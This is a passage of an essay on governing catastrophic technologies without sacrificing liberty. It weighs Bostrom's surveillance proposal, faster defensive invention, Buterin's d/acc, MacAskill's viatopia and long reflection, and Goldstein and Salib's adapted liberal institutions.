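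Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He acknowledges that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. To reduce the risk, the system could require permission from several independent bodies and show officials only the information they needed. He adds that building a careful system in calm times might keep a harsher one from being built in a panic.

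### The surveillance state as a danger

Critics reply that a state with these powers would itself be one of the most likely causes of catastrophe. Governments have killed or starved tens of millions of their own people. To prevent disasters for centuries, a world state would have to stay in power, so it would have reasons to crush opponents, blame minorities for hardship and suppress inventions that might enrich its rivals. It would also want the best weapons and AI for itself, and might develop technologies it banned for everyone else.

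A government with the power to prevent a disaster also may not use it. Many governments subsidise wasteful farming because farmers lobby hard and each taxpayer loses only a little. A world government would face similar pressure, and its citizens could not look abroad for examples of better government.

Bostrom's defenders object that critics treat his analysis as a recommendation. That is partly fair, but it doesn't answer the critics' main claim that surveillance could increase the total risk, even if preventing catastrophe is all that matters. Caplan's rough guess is that there would be a 25% chance of lasting totalitarianism if only one country were left. If that outcome were as bad as the devastation Bostrom fears, a single world government would have to reduce the chance of devastation by about 25 percentage points to be worth the risk. However, global governance doesn't require a single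 government, and narrower institutions would carry less risk of totalitarianism.

Another reply is that the world may need intense surveillance only for a short, unusually dangerous period. Critics doubt that any government would give up such power afterwards. Governments have sometimes given up emergency powers, though. Britain made people carry identity cards in 1939, kept them after the Second World War and abolished them in 1952. But voters could replace the British government, and its officials had far less information than Bostrom's system would collect.

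Some defenders add that a state with very powerful AI would not need to persecute anyone, because no opponent could threaten it. Critics answer that this assumes the AI and its controllers already want what is best for everyone. Even without that assumption, a state might stop killing dissenters once they became harmless, but it would have no obvious reason to make them free.

### Antidotes and the speed of invention

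Opponents of central control have proposed speeding up invention so that antidotes arrive in time. Vaccines, better masks or clean indoor air might stop an engineered virus without surveillance. If the world makes ten relevant inventions a year and the antidote comes twenty inventions after the danger, people are exposed for two years. At forty inventions a year, they are exposed for six months.

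But an antidote doesn't protect people until they can use it. A vaccine has to reach billions of people, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. If making and distributing the vaccine takes a year regardless, cutting the time to invent it from two years to six months shortens the dangerous period from three years to eighteen months. Faster invention also brings the next danger sooner.

Supporters of faster invention reply that an antidote must be cheap as well as effective. If it costs an attacker $5 to infect each person, a vaccine at $1 a dose might be good enough. This standard is sensible, but it doesn't show that every danger has an antidote that meets it. Bostrom's defenders point out that masks and vaccines cannot defeat a true black ball, because a black ball is by definition a technology that devastates the world unless the world changes radically. Surveillance then looks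 necessary mainly because of that definition, which doesn't show whether such a technology is possible.

Civilisation's survival so far is limited evidence that future inventions will be safe. Suppose that people have made 500 million inventions and discoveries without destroying civilisation. The 3/n rule, also used to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate of AI systems, then gives an upper limit of six in a billion on the average risk from each invention. At ten million inventions a year, a risk at that limit would mean a 6% chance of destroying civilisation every year. The past average may also understate the risk from newer inventions if they are more powerful.

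Regulation can go wrong too. A ban on a cheaper way to enrich uranium would stop law-abiding power companies sooner than it would stop North Korea. Critics of central control therefore prefer to fund protective research, which may turn out to be useful even if the project was badly chosen. But some of them accept international monitoring of nuclear weapons, and Bostrom wants to begin with similar narrow measures. The two sides are closer on immediate policy than their argument about surveillance collars and cameras suggests.

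### Technologies that protect people

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up technology selectively. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he quotes a Chinese saying that the sky is high and the emperor is far away. Even despots have had limited attention and relied on local officials, which left people some freedom in practice. He fears that AI could remove those limits and let a board of five people control a whole country. He also doubts that the pursuit of profit alone will produce the right technologies. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed to protect it.

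Buterin calls his approach "d/acc". According to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential acceleration. He objects to plans for saving the world that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

Others who share this aim distinguish technologies that help people achieve whatever they want from technologies that protect each person's freedom to choose. A more powerful AI model is mainly the first kind, since a tyrant can use it as easily as a doctor can. The second kind includes home batteries, which make it harder to cut off a household's electricity, and ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs, which protect everyone in a room without recording what they do.

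Encryption is the clearest example, because it favours the defender so heavily. Someone who has the key can read a message almost instantly. But a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to test them all. Each extra bit would double that time.

Police can often get around encryption by threatening the owner of the key. They can also learn a lot from whom people contact and when. Encryption makes it expensive to spy on everybody at once, but it gives much less protection to someone the government has already singled out.

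Defensive technology also shields people who harm others. Criminals use encryption, and if computers could one day run conscious minds, someone might torture those minds where no inspector could see. Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial answer. They use mathematics to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An AI company might use one to show, without handing over its model, that it had obeyed a treaty. But the method can check only what the rules specify, and someone still has to make sure that the company has no secret computers.

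Another objection is that freedom has depended on ordinary people's ability to threaten rulers. On this view, firearms helped free peasants because a peasant could quickly learn to kill a knight. Better defence could then harm freedom by making rulers safe from their people, and AI weapons would harm it even more. The evidence that private guns protect democracy is weak, but strikes, crowds and mass armies seem to have given people leverage over rulers.

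Goldstein and Salib note that if Bostrom is right about cheap weapons, rulers may have more to fear from citizens in future, and so a reason to share wealth with them. But a weapon that one person can use is a poor source of bargaining power, because nobody can promise that all 8,000 potential bombers will refrain from attacking in the way a union can promise to end a strike. A government facing them would have more reason to watch everyone than to grant concessions. Freedom is probably safest with technologies that give power to large groups but very little to any one person.

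Buterin has also argued that secure places tend to be freer. He contrasts the open steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered, with island powers that valued trade. The pattern has many exceptions. Nomads in Arabia before Islam governed through councils although they had few natural defences, and Japan became a military dictatorship despite being an island country.

Selective acceleration also needs people to keep choosing protective technologies when other work pays better. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* doubts that such a culture would still exist in 2200, because incentives often shape culture. Buterin wants to build the principle into organisations. The news site ForkLog reports that he praised Lido, which controls 24% of the currency users have committed to securing Ethereum but divides its operations among many independent companies.

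As well as defensive technology, Vitalik Buterin proposed making the developers and users of AI legally liable for harm, and creating a global "soft pause" that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99%, according to ChainCatcher's report on his essay "d/acc: one year later" (2025). Governments could pause industrial chips without watching private homes. Someone would still have to control the mechanism, so his proposal reduces the need for central power but does not remove it.

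### Keeping options open

Even with protective technologies, a society has to work out how to make irreversible decisions. MacAskill suggests aiming for "viatopia", a society that is not yet ideal but is well placed to reach a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. It would have a low risk of catastrophe, many options still open and good ways of making decisions together. Governments could help by signing agreements that expire, so that later generations can reconsider them, and by limiting how much power any ruler could gain from AGI.

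MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have also proposed a "long reflection". People would first make themselves safe from disaster, then debate what a good future would be before settling other star systems or making any values permanent. MacAskill thinks this would be worth doing even if it took many centuries.

Goldstein and Salib call these ideas "faint-hearted" liberalism because they sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes about 370 times larger in 200 years. That growth would transform society while people were still debating, so a real pause might require bans on AI development, space settlement and even modest economic growth. If a long reflection means only the debate that free societies already have, it adds nothing.

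People could also ask a superintelligent AI to do the reflecting, which might take only an hour. But if most people rejected its conclusions, they would have to choose between obeying the AI, which would be illiberal, and treating its conclusions as one more opinion, which might change very little.

Goldstein and Salib also object to making viatopia the goal. MacAskill defines viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best future. Suppose a small group with good values could seize power and create such a society, but had only a 20% chance of success. The plan's expected value would be 0.2 × 50%, or 10% of that of the best future. If ordinary liberal democracy was certain to achieve 45%, the coup would be much worse on average, yet it would be the only plan with any chance of reaching viatopia.

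### Adapting liberal institutions

Goldstein and Salib would rather adapt elections, courts, markets and separated powers as problems arise. AI agents with their own goals could receive legal rights and duties, so that courts could punish them and enforce their contracts. An AI that merely carried out its owner's wishes would get no vote, since that would give the owner a second one. Other AIs might be allowed to vote only if each new copy's political views varied randomly, which would make it harder to manufacture supporters by copying an AI.

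MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse worry that the first company or country to reach valuable resources in space could keep them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib, who would trust markets even there, reply that first owners often lose their advantage because others trade with them or invent substitutes. Standard Oil once dominated the American oil industry but does not dominate world markets today. However, the American government broke up Standard Oil in 1911, whereas a company that controlled a distant star system, with AI to defend it, might be beyond the reach of any court.

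A society can postpone a few irreversible choices without stopping everything else, and this is the best answer to the charge of faint-heartedness. Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which put territorial claims there on hold. A later agreement banned mining, and from 2048 its main members can call a conference to review that ban. The world economy kept growing, and nobody had to give up elections or free speech.

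This answer also fits Goldstein and Salib's own arguments. They value elections because voters can correct mistakes, but voters cannot correct a permanent one. They also want constitutions to protect the rules on AI voting from ordinary majorities, so they accept that some decisions need special limits. In the coup example, MacAskill can treat viatopia as a description of a good position to be in, without having to prefer every plan that might reach it to every plan that would not.

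The answer works less well for a period of reflection that lasts centuries and covers all advanced AI. Antarctica was remote, and its minerals were not worth a war. But a country that broke an agreement on AI might gain a decisive military advantage, so each country would want proof that the others were keeping their word.

Proving that everyone is keeping an agreement to wait would restrict liberty more if more people were able to break it. Inspectors can watch a few hundred large data centres or rocket sites without watching everyone's home, much as nuclear inspectors check uranium plants. If dangerous AI could one day run on an ordinary laptop, enforcement would start to resemble Bostrom's panopticon. An agreement to wait is therefore easiest to reconcile with liberal rights while the technology is still too expensive for most people to build.

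### What each proposal assumes about history

Bostrom's hypothesis is about technology and does not depend on any view of how liberal rights arose. The proposed responses do, because each assumes something about what makes rights fragile or keeps them secure:

| Proposal | View of history it relies on | It would look weaker if |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance that several independent bodies must approve | Shared government is old and widespread, so people can divide even very great power | agencies regularly evaded the approvals that the law already requires |
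| Faster invention without central control | Liberal institutions win and adapt, partly because open inquiry solves problems | defences usually reached people long after the danger did |
| Technologies that protect people | Liberal democracy is an exception that depends on special conditions, which new tools might preserve | governments that could not spy on everyone turned out to repress people just as effectively in other ways |
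| Temporary commitments and a long reflection | Chance and effort won many rights, so people may need more time to discover their mistakes | states usually abandoned such commitments once breaking them became profitable |
| Adapted elections, courts and markets | Liberal institutions win and adapt | legislatures usually responded to new technologies too late to prevent permanent damage |

Critics of the surveillance state also rely on the view that liberal rights are a historical exception, since they expect rulers without effective checks to abuse their power. People who think liberal institutions adapt well have more reason to believe courts could control a surveillance state, but less reason to think the world needs one.

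Biology could provide the earliest test of whether dangerous technology can be governed without giving up liberties. Researchers could measure, without making a dangerous pathogen, how much training and money someone would need to make one. Governments could run drills to see how quickly masks, clean air and vaccines would contain an outbreak. If making a pathogen continues to take a lot of skill, or the defences work within weeks, checks on laboratories and DNA companies should be enough. If untrained people could soon make a pathogen that no defence could contain, Bostrom's critics would have to explain what besides surveillance could stop them.
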